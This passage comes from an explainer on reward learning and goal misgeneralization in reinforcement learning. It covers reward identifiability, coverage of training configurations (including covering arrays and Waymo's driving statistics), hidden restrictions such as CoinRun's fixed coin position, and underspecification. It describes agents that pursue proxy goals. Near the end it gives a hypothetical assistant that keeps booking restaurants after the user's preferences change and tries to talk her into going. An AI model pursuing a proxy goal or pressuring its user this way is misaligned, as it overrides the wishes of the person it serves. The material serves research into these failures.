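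No number of experts is enough to determine the reward function if the environment includes a variable that evolves on its own, such as the weather or the stock market. For example, an agent would receive a reward for every windy day whatever it did, so the reward would not affect its behaviour.

### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

Whether such a gap matters depends on what the learned reward function is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* states the condition formally. Let $f$ turn a reward function into the data it would produce, and let $g$ turn it into whatever the user wants to compute, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if, for all reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$,

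$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

An unknown reward for windy days passes this test as long as the agent cannot affect the wind. The reward would fail if the agent later gained some control over the wind, because the agent would then have a reason to use that control.

If the learned reward function will only be used to train an agent in the same environment, most kinds of data are sufficient. Training in a new environment requires more, but the reward function still doesn't have to be fully identified. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward function compatible with experts in two environments yields an optimal policy in a third exactly when observing an expert there would not narrow down the reward function any further. They tested this in a grid where wind made the reward function impossible to identify. After they observed four experts, each under a different wind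 pattern, any reward function compatible with all four was good enough to train an agent under a new pattern.

Without such a condition, even a slight change in dynamics can matter. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and rewards may depend on which one follows. Rewards of 1 for both states fit the expert's behaviour as well as rewards of 101 for A and −99 for B, since both pairs average 1. If the probability of A rises to 51%, the second pair averages 3, while the first still averages 1. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the standard methods, given one environment, cannot guarantee an optimal policy under different dynamics, however small the difference. This is a worst case, and a learner that favours simple reward functions would probably not choose 101 and −99. But any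 guarantee would then depend on the learner's inductive bias, since both pairs fit the data.

### Choosing environments on a budget

People can answer only a limited number of questions, so it matters where a learner asks them. Larian and colleagues consider a teacher who can give demonstrations, compare two paths, correct a path or stop the agent in an emergency. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the range of possible reward weights most, because each one implicitly compares the chosen actions with all the alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it more than demonstrations did, because they can also rank two bad paths.

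Their method first lists every distinct inequality that feedback in the training environments could supply. It then repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new inequalities until all are covered, and chooses individual pieces of feedback in the same way. They tested it on 50 small grids and 50 mazes with lava, holding out ten of each. In the grids, the learned reward functions produced zero regret on the held-out environments, while those learned from the same amount of randomly chosen feedback produced substantial regret.

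The method and random choice used similar numbers of environments. With demonstrations in the grids, the method used 4.3 on average and random choice used 5.2, so the information in the feedback mattered more than the number of environments it came from. However, the method also selected the feedback within each environment, and the comparison does not separate the effect of that selection from the effect of choosing the environments.

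The teacher in this scheme uses the true weights to work out which inequalities are available, so the scheme is a way to convey a known goal efficiently. Designers who are unsure of the weights would need something closer to Amin and Singh's greedy rule, which does not need the true weights to select environments.

### What the theorems take for granted

The example with two weights worked because someone had already listed cheese and corner as the features that might matter. If the person also cares whether the cheese is fresh, and all the cheese in the mazes is fresh, no choice there can reveal it. Amin and Singh avoid listing features by giving every state its own reward, but then all the environments must share the same states, and the result doesn't cover new states. Knowing the features can also make it possible to identify a reward function that otherwise couldn't be identified. In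 a model of a firm's investment decisions, where productivity fluctuated on its own, observing two experts was not enough to identify the reward function until Rolland and colleagues restricted it to a weighted sum of three known quantities: output, remaining capital and new investment.

The learner must also know how each environment works. Rolland and colleagues warn that their rank test is very sensitive to small errors in estimated dynamics, and derive a stricter version that allows for these errors.

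The demonstrators also have to be good. If a person who wants only cheese once steers to the corner by mistake when the cheese is elsewhere, an exact learner infers that $w_{\text{corner}} \geq w_{\text{cheese}}$ and rules out the true reward function. The strictness that lets 21 environments suffice also makes the method fragile. Skalse and Abate prove that if inference assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator, it tolerates no departure from that assumption. Inference that allows for noisy choices still recovers a reward function with the right optimal policies if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

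Where these assumptions hold, a modest number of well-chosen environments can determine the reward function precisely enough for its intended use. The designers would then have a correct reward function, as the CoinRun experimenters did from the start, but their agent could still learn to pursue something else, just as the CoinRun agent learned to run past the coin.

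## Why can the space of configurations not simply be sampled until it is covered?

The number of configurations grows too quickly with the number of features for designers to train on them all. Full coverage would help designers who have the right reward function but don't know which proxy their agent might learn, because it would include the configurations that separate the proxy from the intended goal. But a maze game with 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether there is a dish or a locked door, has $2^{30}$ configurations, just over a billion, and each further yes-or-no feature doubles the number. Twenty features with ten possible values each give $10^{20}$ configurations. A simulator that ran through a million of these every second would need about three million years to visit them all once.

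Even toy mazes can have too many layouts to cover by sampling. If every square of a 13-by-13 grid can be either wall or open floor, there are $2^{169}$ layouts, or about $7 \times 10^{50}$, without counting the possible positions of the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on such grids, using about 1.5 million mazes per run.

Random sampling is also slower than going through the configurations one by one, because it draws some of them more than once. After as many draws as there are configurations, about 37% of them have still not been drawn. Drawing each of $2^{30}$ equally likely configurations at least once takes about 23 billion draws on average.

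### What random draws miss

An agent does not need to see each configuration individually, so it makes more sense to count types, such as "all mazes with the cheese behind a locked door". If a type makes up a share $\alpha$ of the training distribution, the chance that $n$ independent draws all miss it is

$$(1-\alpha)^n \approx e^{-\alpha n}.$$

If a type of configuration has a frequency of 0.00001, a run of 100,000 draws contains one example on average but has about a 37% chance of containing none. Reducing that chance to 5% takes almost 300,000 draws, or about $3/\alpha$ for a type with frequency $\alpha$.

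A single type this rare hardly matters, but there may be many such types. Suppose that 1,000 different types each have a frequency of 0.00001, so together they make up 1% of the configurations the agent meets. After 100,000 draws, the agent will still not have seen about 368 of them. Even if deployment has the same distribution as training, about one in every 270 configurations will then be of a type the agent never saw in training.

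### How far a car would have to drive

Road driving is the best-documented real case of this arithmetic. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate that they are as safe as people. Their report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, concerns testing and not training, but the formula is the one above. If a car has a probability $F$ of a fatal failure in any given mile, its reliability per mile is $R = 1 - F$, and the chance that it drives $n$ miles without a failure is $R^n$. To claim with confidence $C$ that the failure rate is no higher than $F$, the car must drive so far without failure that a car with that rate would have managed it with a probability of only $1 - C$. Setting $R^n = 1 - C$ gives

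$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}.$$

Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013, so $F = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than this, self-driving cars would have to drive $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1 - F) \approx (-3.00) / (-1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles, without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

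Human drivers would have about three deaths over the same distance. A program that learned only from the road would therefore encounter about three fatal situations, the kind that matter most, and these might have little in common. Measuring the fatality rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, which would require 8.8 billion miles of driving if the cars are as dangerous as human drivers. The same 100 cars would need 400 years to drive that far.

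Using more cars would cover the 8.8 billion miles sooner. A contributor to a system safety mailing list pointed out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would do it in 14 years. But putting a fleet of that size on public roads would already be deployment, so the evidence would arrive too late to decide whether to deploy it.

Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has come close to the smaller figure. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, but says this is still too few for a statistically significant comparison of deaths in the areas where it operates. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, according to the Arizona news report *Data*. If that death counts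 as one failure, regardless of fault, Kalra and Paddock's method requires about 435 million miles instead of 275 million.

Measuring more frequent events takes far fewer miles. Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, analysed about 50 million of Waymo's miles. It found 1.28 crashes of the kind people normally report to the police per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Yet half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, so the two groups evidently drove through different mixes of situations. Waymo's own comparison leaves out freeways and includes little or no snow. In May 2026, the company suspended its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities because it needed to improve how its cars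 handle freeway construction sites. Freeways and construction sites are both ordinary, but a fleet can drive a very long way without getting enough practice at the two together.

### Simulated miles

Developers therefore make up most of the distance in simulation. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) said its software had driven nearly 200 million miles on the road and billions in virtual worlds, and announced the Waymo World Model, a new generator for those worlds. A world model is a network that has learned to predict how a scene looks and changes as someone moves through it. Waymo adapted its model from Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos, and trained it to produce laser sensor output as well as camera images.

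Engineers can control the simulated scenes in three ways. They can change what the car does, for instance to test whether it could safely have kept going where it gave way on the real road. They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users. They can also use a written description to set the weather, the time of day or an entire scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) describes the purpose as training on such edge cases. Waymo published videos of the scenes but no figures on how well driving learned in them carries over to real roads.

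Records of past accidents are another source of rare situations. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver or the other with their software. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to react. A fleet would have to drive about 92 million miles for each death to get the same number of fatal situations by waiting for them.

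In simulation, an engineer can make any situation they think of more common, for example by raising the frequency of elephants from practically zero to one scene in ten. Situations that nobody requests are still as unlikely to be sampled as before.

### Breaking correlations without visiting everything

Designers may not need to cover the whole space. To teach an agent to go for the coin and not the end of the level, they only have to break the correlation between the two, without combining every coin position with every arrangement of monsters and platforms. If every misleading correlation involves just a few features, a small, well-chosen set of configurations could break them all.

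Software testers have turned this idea into a method. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the American standards institute NIST, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) observe that most software failures depend on one setting or a few together. A program may fail only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300, whatever its other settings are. To catch failures that depend on two settings, it is enough to test every pair of values at least once, and a single test can check many pairs at once. A list of tests that includes every combination of values for any two settings is called a covering array of strength 2. An array of strength 3 includes every combination for any three settings, and so on.

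The smallest useful example has three yes-or-no features and four tests. Here the features describe where the cheese lies in a maze.

| Maze | Cheese in the corner | Cheese on the dish | Cheese on a red tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | no | yes |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. A mouse that always goes to the corner fails in mazes 3 and 4, and one that always goes to the dish fails in mazes 2 and 4.

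The savings increase with the number of features. According to *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, the largest number of yes-or-no features whose pairs $N$ tests can cover is

$$k = \binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2 \rceil}.$$

For eight tests, this gives 35 features. Each feature is absent in test 1 and present in exactly four of the other seven tests. There are 35 ways to choose those four, one for each feature. Any two features are both absent in test 1, and since four plus four is more than seven, they are both present in at least one other test. They are present in equally many tests but not in all the same ones, so each also appears in some test without the other. Eight mazes therefore contain every combination of values for any two of the 30 features that gave a billion configurations. Fourteen would be enough for 1,000 features, because the number of tests grows roughly with the logarithm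 of the number of features.

Features with more values require more tests, but the handbook chapter *Combinatorial Testing* reports that as few as 45 tests cover all pairs of values for 20 features with five values each, out of about 95 trillion combinations. Kuhn and colleagues state that the number of tests needed to cover all $t$-way combinations of $n$ features with $v$ values each grows in proportion to $v^t \log n$. In one of their examples, 13 tests cover all three-way combinations of ten text-formatting options, which have 1,024 combinations in total.

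Designers who train in a simulator may not need a carefully built array. Kuhn and colleagues found that it took more than 900 random tests to cover what an array covered in 151. That difference matters if each test takes a lot of time or money, but a simulator can produce mazes quickly and at little cost. If a generator sets each of 30 yes-or-no features by an independent coin toss, 40 random mazes have about a 98% chance of containing every combination of values for every two features. This coverage depends on the generator varying the features independently of each other.

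### Where the shortcut falls short

The table also shows how a proxy can go undetected. Mazes 1 to 4 break every correlation between the cheese and a single landmark, and they include every pair of values. But in all four, the cheese is in the corner, on the dish or on a red tile, so a mouse that searches those places in turn always finds it and loses only a little time. The mouse fails when the cheese is in none of those places, a combination the array doesn't contain.

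Raising the strength to 3 would add it. The strength needed depends on how many features a proxy can combine, and there are data on this for software. In a NASA database application, 67% of failures needed only one setting to trigger them, 93% needed at most two, and 98% needed at most three. Across the systems that Kuhn and colleagues examined, no failure needed more than six. They warn that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more.

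It is doubtful whether these numbers carry over to trained agents. They come from medical devices, a web browser, a server and a database, where programmers wrote the faulty conditions by hand, a few at a time, whereas a neural network can base its choice on thousands of pixels at once. However, Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour proxies that rest on simple features, and if they are right, testing combinations of only a few features might catch most of them. The number of tests is not necessarily prohibitive either. Covering all six-way combinations of 20 features with ten values each takes at least a million configurations, which is a lot for a road test but less than one of the maze runs.

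Listing the features is the harder requirement. An array covers only combinations of the features its designers have named, so a correlation with any other feature can survive whatever the array's strength. A list for CoinRun would probably include the monsters, the gaps, the height of the platforms and the background. If it left out the position of the coin, the coin could stay at the right-hand end of every level, and the agent could still learn to go right instead of pursuing the coin.

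Features such as distance and speed vary continuously, so testers have to pick a few values to stand for the whole range. If they had tested the program above only at pressures of 20 and 50, they would have missed the fault below 10. Similarly, an agent that goes for the cheese when it is within five squares and for the corner otherwise would pass every test that put the cheese two or four squares away.

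Testers must also know the right answer for each test, which Kuhn and colleagues call the oracle problem. For an agent, the answer takes the form of a reward. In CoinRun, the right reward is clear even when the coin is somewhere odd. But if a generator puts a car in front of floating furniture, someone must decide whether the car should wait, turn round or push through.

Even a complete array is not guaranteed to affect what the agent learns. One failed test is enough to expose a bug, but training responds to average reward. Suppose designers add the eight mazes from the earlier example to ordinary training, where together they make up 0.1% of the total. A proxy that fails in one of the eight then loses at most 0.0125% of the possible reward, which may well fall within the tolerance in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem.

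Training on the array alone would give each maze a weight of one eighth, but an agent can memorize eight mazes. To prevent this, the designers would have to rebuild each of the eight combinations in thousands of different layouts. This is feasible for pairs, but at strength 6 with ten values per feature, each combination makes up about one millionth of an evenly weighted array, so an agent pursuing a proxy that fails in only one of them loses almost no reward. This dilution is one reason to choose training configurations where the current agent does badly instead of using a fixed list.

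### What variety on a large scale has achieved

Agents can become competent after seeing a tiny part of the space. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply, each for 256 million steps. They repeated the experiment five times with new levels. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did substantially worse on unseen levels than on familiar ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. Agents with an unlimited supply, which saw about two million different levels, did best.

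The game has $2^{32}$ level numbers, about 4.3 billion, so even two million levels are less than 0.05% of them. How much variety an agent needed also depended on the agent, since a deeper network did better on unseen levels at every training set size. This supports the idea that an agent can become skilled without training on every configuration.

But the result gives no information about the agents' goals. The coin was at the far right in every training and test level, so the gap between training and test scores could disappear whether the agents pursued the coin or the right-hand end.

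In CoinRun-Platforms, a variant from the same experiments, several coins are scattered at random over the platforms of a larger level, and the agent has to explore and sometimes retrace its steps to collect them all. Agents overfitted with up to around 4,000 training levels, much as in the original game. So agents needed a similar variety of levels to become competent at either game, yet a habit of running to the right would be nearly perfect in the original and would miss coins in CoinRun-Platforms. That difference came from a single choice about where the generator puts coins, and the number of levels was almost irrelevant to it.

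In 2021, DeepMind varied tasks as well as levels. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* describes XLand, a generator of simulated three-dimensional worlds and games. After playing about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, the agents could make progress in games they had never played, including forms of hide and seek and capture the flag. Each agent received a description of its current goal as part of its input, and the same kind of world came with many different goals, so an agent that always ran to the same object would have lost reward in a large share of the games. Good scores in XLand are therefore some evidence that the agents followed the stated goal, at least for the kinds of goals the generator could express, which were relations between objects and players, such as standing near a purple cube.

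Worlds like XLand vary only the features that their programmers made adjustable. World models such as Genie 3 are less limited, because they can turn a one-sentence prompt into a scene full of details that nobody specified. This unplanned variety could break correlations that nobody would have thought to look for. World models are also becoming more accessible. PYMNTS's *Google World Model AI Accelerates Waymo Robotaxi Expansion* reports that Google opened Project Genie, an experimental prototype built on Genie 3, to some paying subscribers in the United States in January 2026.

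How many correlations the model breaks depends on the videos it learned from. One of Waymo's scenes shows a tropical street with palm trees under snow. The two seldom appear together in real footage, so a model that imitates footage would presumably seldom combine them without an explicit request. Details that the request leaves unspecified still vary, but they tend to vary together as they do in the videos.

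Generated scenes could still provide the evidence about goals that crash statistics lack. Software that avoids hitting anything at all would have a low crash rate in Phoenix, but so would software that avoids only the kinds of things commonly found on the streets there. Another of Waymo's scenes, a lion in the road, would distinguish the two, but engineers would have to score the software on such scenes separately from the billions of ordinary miles.

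## What if every training environment shares a restriction nobody noticed?

The support of a training distribution is the set of configurations it can produce. Sampling more environments eventually turns up rare configurations within the support, but never any outside it. The original CoinRun generator put the coin at the right-hand end of every level, so generating two billion levels instead of two million would not have produced a level with the coin anywhere else.

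### Why a test from the same generator doesn't help

Suppose two laboratories train agents on these levels with the same network, training method and random seed. One wants an agent that gets the coin and rewards it for touching the coin, while the other wants an agent that gets to the end of the level and rewards it for arriving there. The agents start out identical, so they make the same moves in the first level, and because the coin is at the end, they receive the same rewards. The training method updates the network using only observations, actions and rewards, so it changes both networks in the same way. This repeats in every level, and the laboratories end up with two copies of the same agent. If a later level has the coin in the middle, this agent will either take the coin, which ends the run, or pass it by, so one of the laboratories won't get the behavior it wanted.

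In general, suppose that the intended goal $R$ and the proxy goal $\tilde{R}$ give the same rewards in every run that is possible within the support. Then

$$V^{R}(\pi;\theta) = V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and every } \theta \text{ with } \Lambda(\theta) > 0.$$

Every policy therefore has the same average return under both goals. A held-out test measures this average on configurations the agent has not seen, but if they come from the same generator, the two goals give equal returns on each of them too. If the goals agree only about which behaviour is best, their rewards can differ, but an agent that has learned to act optimally on every configuration the generator can produce still gets a perfect score whichever goal it pursues.

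Held-out tests remain useful for detecting memorization. For *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents trained on 100 levels completed about 63% of unseen levels, and agents trained on 100,000 completed more than 99%. The higher score is good evidence that an agent can complete new levels, but not that it pursues any particular goal.

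The agent may still have learned the right goal. One of the two imaginary laboratories may get exactly the agent it wanted, but its choice of reward function would not be the reason.

### How the coin's position escaped attention

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* mentioned CoinRun's restriction when the game came out in 2018. The coin's position hardly matters for measuring memorization, and becomes important only when someone asks what the agent is pursuing.

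Two years later, Hilton and colleagues trained an agent for about 2 billion time steps and examined its network, and their results seemed to show that the agent valued the coin. They studied the agent's critic, whose output in this game is roughly the estimated chance of finishing the level. For an indication of which objects on the screen the estimate depended on, they gradually raised the activity of one layer of the network from zero to its actual level and recorded how much each part of the layer added to the estimate. These contributions add up to the total change in the estimate. Coins usually raised the estimate and enemies usually lowered it. In one frame, the network responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as if it were a coin, and the estimate jumped from 95% to 98%.

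The researchers checked part of this account by editing the network. When they removed the feature that detected buzzsaws, the agent failed 12.76% of levels because of buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, while other failures hardly changed. They made a similar edit for enemies moving left, but not for coins.

They also gave a reason to be careful with their method. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, with much the same effect. By the same reasoning, it could add nothing for the coin and 2 points for the wall, so training on these levels does not determine how the network divides the increase between them.

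The test that separated coin and wall came in 2021, when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin and their agent ran past it. They also tried the network that Hilton and colleagues had published, and it did the same. (That network had trained on a slightly different version of the game, so the coin's position was not the only thing that had changed for it.)

The evidence that their own critic favoured the end wall over the coin comes from 950 images of different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates at any stage. This need not contradict the earlier study, which examined a different network on levels where every coin was near the end wall. The shape that the earlier network mistook for a coin was also next to a wall. A detector that responds to coins beside walls could raise the estimate there but have little effect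 on it when a coin lies in the open.

Someone who read the critic correctly would still not have predicted where the agent would go. A policy that agreed with this critic would have stopped at the end wall, but the agent ran through the wall every time it was permeable. The two disagreed even though training adjusts the policy towards actions that turn out well by the critic's estimates. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy and the critic have different inductive biases, and they warn that a policy could pursue a proxy even if the critic had learned the true values.

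### Where such restrictions come from

CoinRun's restriction came from the generator's code, but code can also introduce regularities that nobody chose. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that the background pictures in a maze game from the same family contain certain colours more than others. This makes some objects easier to see than others, which can affect what an agent learns to look for.

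The physics of a simulated world can be just as restrictive. The end wall in CoinRun was solid throughout training, so "move right" and "be at the wall" led to the same place. Moving the coin did not separate these two goals; that required changing how the walls worked.

When the training data come from the real world, the restriction may lie in where people collected them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied an image classifier that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The training photographs came from a programme in the United States and from eye hospitals in India. The researchers trained ten copies of the classifier that differed only in the random starting values of the last stage of training, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera that had taken none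 of the training photographs.

The copies differed more in accuracy on the new camera than on the standard test. The new camera supplied only 287 photographs, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the smaller sample does not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). The researchers also compared two copies' predicted probabilities of disease with how often it was present. The two copies were almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar types of camera, but their calibration clearly differed on the fifth. Because these were classifiers, the experiment concerns what a network learns to detect rather than what an agent pursues.

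A generator can also include every relevant configuration and still leave gaps, because the states an agent visits depend on what it can do. Langosco and colleagues note that every update to the policy shifts the training distribution. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* describes a possible example, a gridworld in which an agent earns reward by chopping down trees. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing, so the best strategy is to keep seven or eight alive. The agent first learned to chop however few trees remained, and later learned to chop only when there were more than six.

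One plausible reason is that an unskilled agent cannot clear the forest. As long as trees are plentiful, chopping whenever possible and chopping sustainably earn the same reward. The rewards differ only once the agent is skilled enough to run out of trees. This agent kept learning and could correct itself. If training had stopped just before it became that skilled, it might have first faced scarcity in deployment. One proposal is to give weak agents extra abilities during training so that they reach such states earlier.

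### What decides the outcome when the rewards do not

If two goals earn the same reward in every environment that training can produce, the agent's inductive bias determines which one it pursues. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, so "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" were equally good goals in training. In 102 test runs with a yellow gem and a red line, the agent usually chose the gem, so it seemed to favour colour over shape.

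When Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried to reproduce the result, they found that the agent often could not see the line. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the image to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, this leaves each square only two or three pixels wide, and the thin line can disappear. In a sample of 100 levels, the line was invisible about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. In many of the tests, the agent may have chosen the gem because it could see nothing else. Shrinking the image had introduced a restriction that people watching the game at full size could not notice.

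They rebuilt the experiment in a 5-by-5 maze with objects that stayed visible in the agent's view. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the sequence of mazes. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem. A general preference for colour over shape cannot explain the difference, since neither line was yellow.

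Their explanation is based on how a computer stores colour. The agent receives separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue, and a yellow object appears in both the red and green grids. An agent that has learned to find its target in the green grid can detect a yellow gem and a green line, but not a red line. An agent that relies on the red grid can detect the gem but not the green line, so it goes to the gem. Both agents do equally well in training, and the seed helps determine which grid an agent relies on.

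When black backgrounds replaced the textured ones, roughly half the agents favoured a red line and half a green one, although many had no strong preference. How strongly an agent favoured green over red accounted for about 56% of the variation in how often agents chose a yellow gem over a red line.

Colour grids do not explain all of the agents' choices. The researchers trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line is visible only in the red grid, where a yellow line looks the same, so the researchers expected these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem. About half chose the gem, and the researchers could not say why.

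They also found rare exceptions. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A designer who trains and tests a handful of agents would probably never see such an exception, but the next training run might produce one. Agents may not even settle on one goal. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, report that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, often for no reason the researchers could identify. They suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues on a given occasion.

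### Models with equal scores that behave differently

The same thing happens well beyond mazes. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with similar scores on held-out data from the training distribution. They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic, which has two unknowns: the rate $\beta$ at which infected people infect others while almost everyone is still susceptible, and the average number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate

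$$\beta - \frac{1}{D},$$

so early data determine this difference but not the two numbers behind it. Suppose the rate is 0.1 a day. An infection rate of 0.2 and ten infectious days fit perfectly, and so do an infection rate of 0.6 and two infectious days. But in the first case about 15% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 1.5%. More counts from the early weeks would not help, because all of them come from the same restricted situation. Evidence of another kind would, such as medical data on how long patients stay infectious.

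D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same effect in neural networks by training 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary test pictures, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures gave little indication of its accuracy on pixelated ones. On photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, two copies gave different labels about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time on ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object.

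This differs from a case in which the training data favour the wrong answer. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs did not show, so a classifier that ignored the ink would have scored worse in training. Every copy of such a classifier would probably learn to rely on the ink. When copies score equally well but then behave differently, this indicates that the training data did not determine which behaviour they would learn.

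A designer who retrains an agent ten times and gets the same behaviour each time cannot conclude that the rewards determined its goal. The inductive bias may be strong enough to produce the same goal every time, whether or not it is the intended one. Langosco and colleagues saw the same failures when they repeated training with different seeds, even though an agent that went for the coin in CoinRun would have earned just as much reward during training.

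The cause of such a strong bias is uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* proposes that training favours goals that need fewer of the network's parameters. If a network had only three parameters, the networks with a goal that fixes one parameter would form a surface, while those with a goal that fixes two would form a line. Training would be more likely to land on the surface. "Go to the end" may be simpler in this sense than "get the coin and go to the end". The paper acknowledges that this proposal is an untested guess. The proposal also would not help predict a choice between equally simple candidates, such as the red grid and the green one.

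### Can designers find the restriction first?

Before deployment, designers can change something that was constant in training and see what the agent does. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests of this kind wherever an ordinary test cannot guarantee the behaviour people need. One useful method is to change a single feature of an input and check whether the output changes as it should, as in the comparison of images with and without a coin. If the agent does badly, designers still have to find out whether it is confused or competently pursuing something else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this by also scoring their agents on the proxy's reward function, which is possible only for a proxy that someone has already identified.

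Retraining with new seeds requires less foresight. If ten copies do equally well in training but behave differently in some odd environment, the difference reveals an ambiguity even if nobody knows its cause. But this only works if the environment makes the copies behave differently, and the CoinRun agents would all have behaved the same way even with the coin visible behind them.

Another approach is to forecast an agent's goals from its training. Brown and Young borrow from psychological models of how animals learn associations, and propose that a few hidden variables, which change predictably during training, determine an agent's goals. They successfully predicted agents' choices between objects in toy mazes, which is encouraging. Still, they had chosen to vary colour and shape, and such a forecast would be of little help with a feature that nobody had included.

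Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, could in principle reveal a feature that no one thought to test. But Hilton and colleagues suspect that a network develops features people can understand only where its training was varied enough. If they are right, a restriction shared by all the training environments could also make the network harder to understand on that point. Two researchers judged how often the features of several CoinRun agents made sense, and on average about 84% did after training on 100,000 levels, compared with 20% after training on 100. The judgements were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis highly unproven. Features that are easy to understand can also mislead, as the coin detector did about what the agent would do.

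Some researchers avoid the problem by training policies that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a method for training decision trees, in which a series of simple tests on the state leads to an action. Its case study uses a small gridworld where the goal is always in the top right-hand corner and the lava never moves. Running the agent with both in random places checks for goal misgeneralization, and a person can inspect the tree to find the rule behind the agent's behaviour. A later policy solved the randomized versions and was still readable. This is a favourable case because the gridworld's designers built it to test for this failure. A tree small enough to read also probably couldn't play a game from thousands of pixels.

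CoinRun suggests that people can overlook a restriction even when they have the information needed to notice it. Anyone who read the game's description knew where the coin was, and Hilton and colleagues had pointed out that it always appeared with a long wall. But nobody had treated the coin's position as something that could change.

If a person wrote the code that generates the environments, an auditor can search it systematically for shared restrictions. The code makes a limited number of random choices, and everything else is either constant or follows from them. The auditor could go through the constants and consider what the agent might do if each one changed, starting with those like the position of the coin and perhaps leaving the solidity of the walls until much later. Hospital photographs have no such code to inspect. The ten retinal classifiers performed alike on the standard test,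 so finding the differences between them depended on someone thinking to try a different camera.

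## What happens when the world changes after training?

Suppose designers find every hidden constant in their generator, vary each one often enough, and get an agent that pursues the intended goal in every configuration on their list. The list still reflects only what they knew about the world when they wrote it. The proof that full coverage works sums regret over configurations with nonzero probability in training, so zero average regret guarantees nothing about how the agent will behave in a configuration that becomes possible later.

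Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to organize Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. The goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange what Alice would prefer" nearly always led to the same booking. Once the pandemic starts, Alice prefers video calls. An assistant whose goal is to book restaurants keeps reserving tables even if it knows this, and may try to talk her into going. Designers could have thought of a pandemic, but countless other conditions also stay fixed throughout training. Shah and colleagues mention, for example, that there is no major world war and that quantum computers have not replaced ordinary ones.

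Even if nothing new appears, a change in frequencies can be enough. Recall that when returns lie between 0 and 1, training to within $\varepsilon$ of the best average still lets an agent lose up to $\varepsilon/\alpha$ on average in configurations whose share of training, $\alpha$, is at least $\varepsilon$. If their share rises to $\beta$ in deployment, they can reduce the agent's average return by as much as

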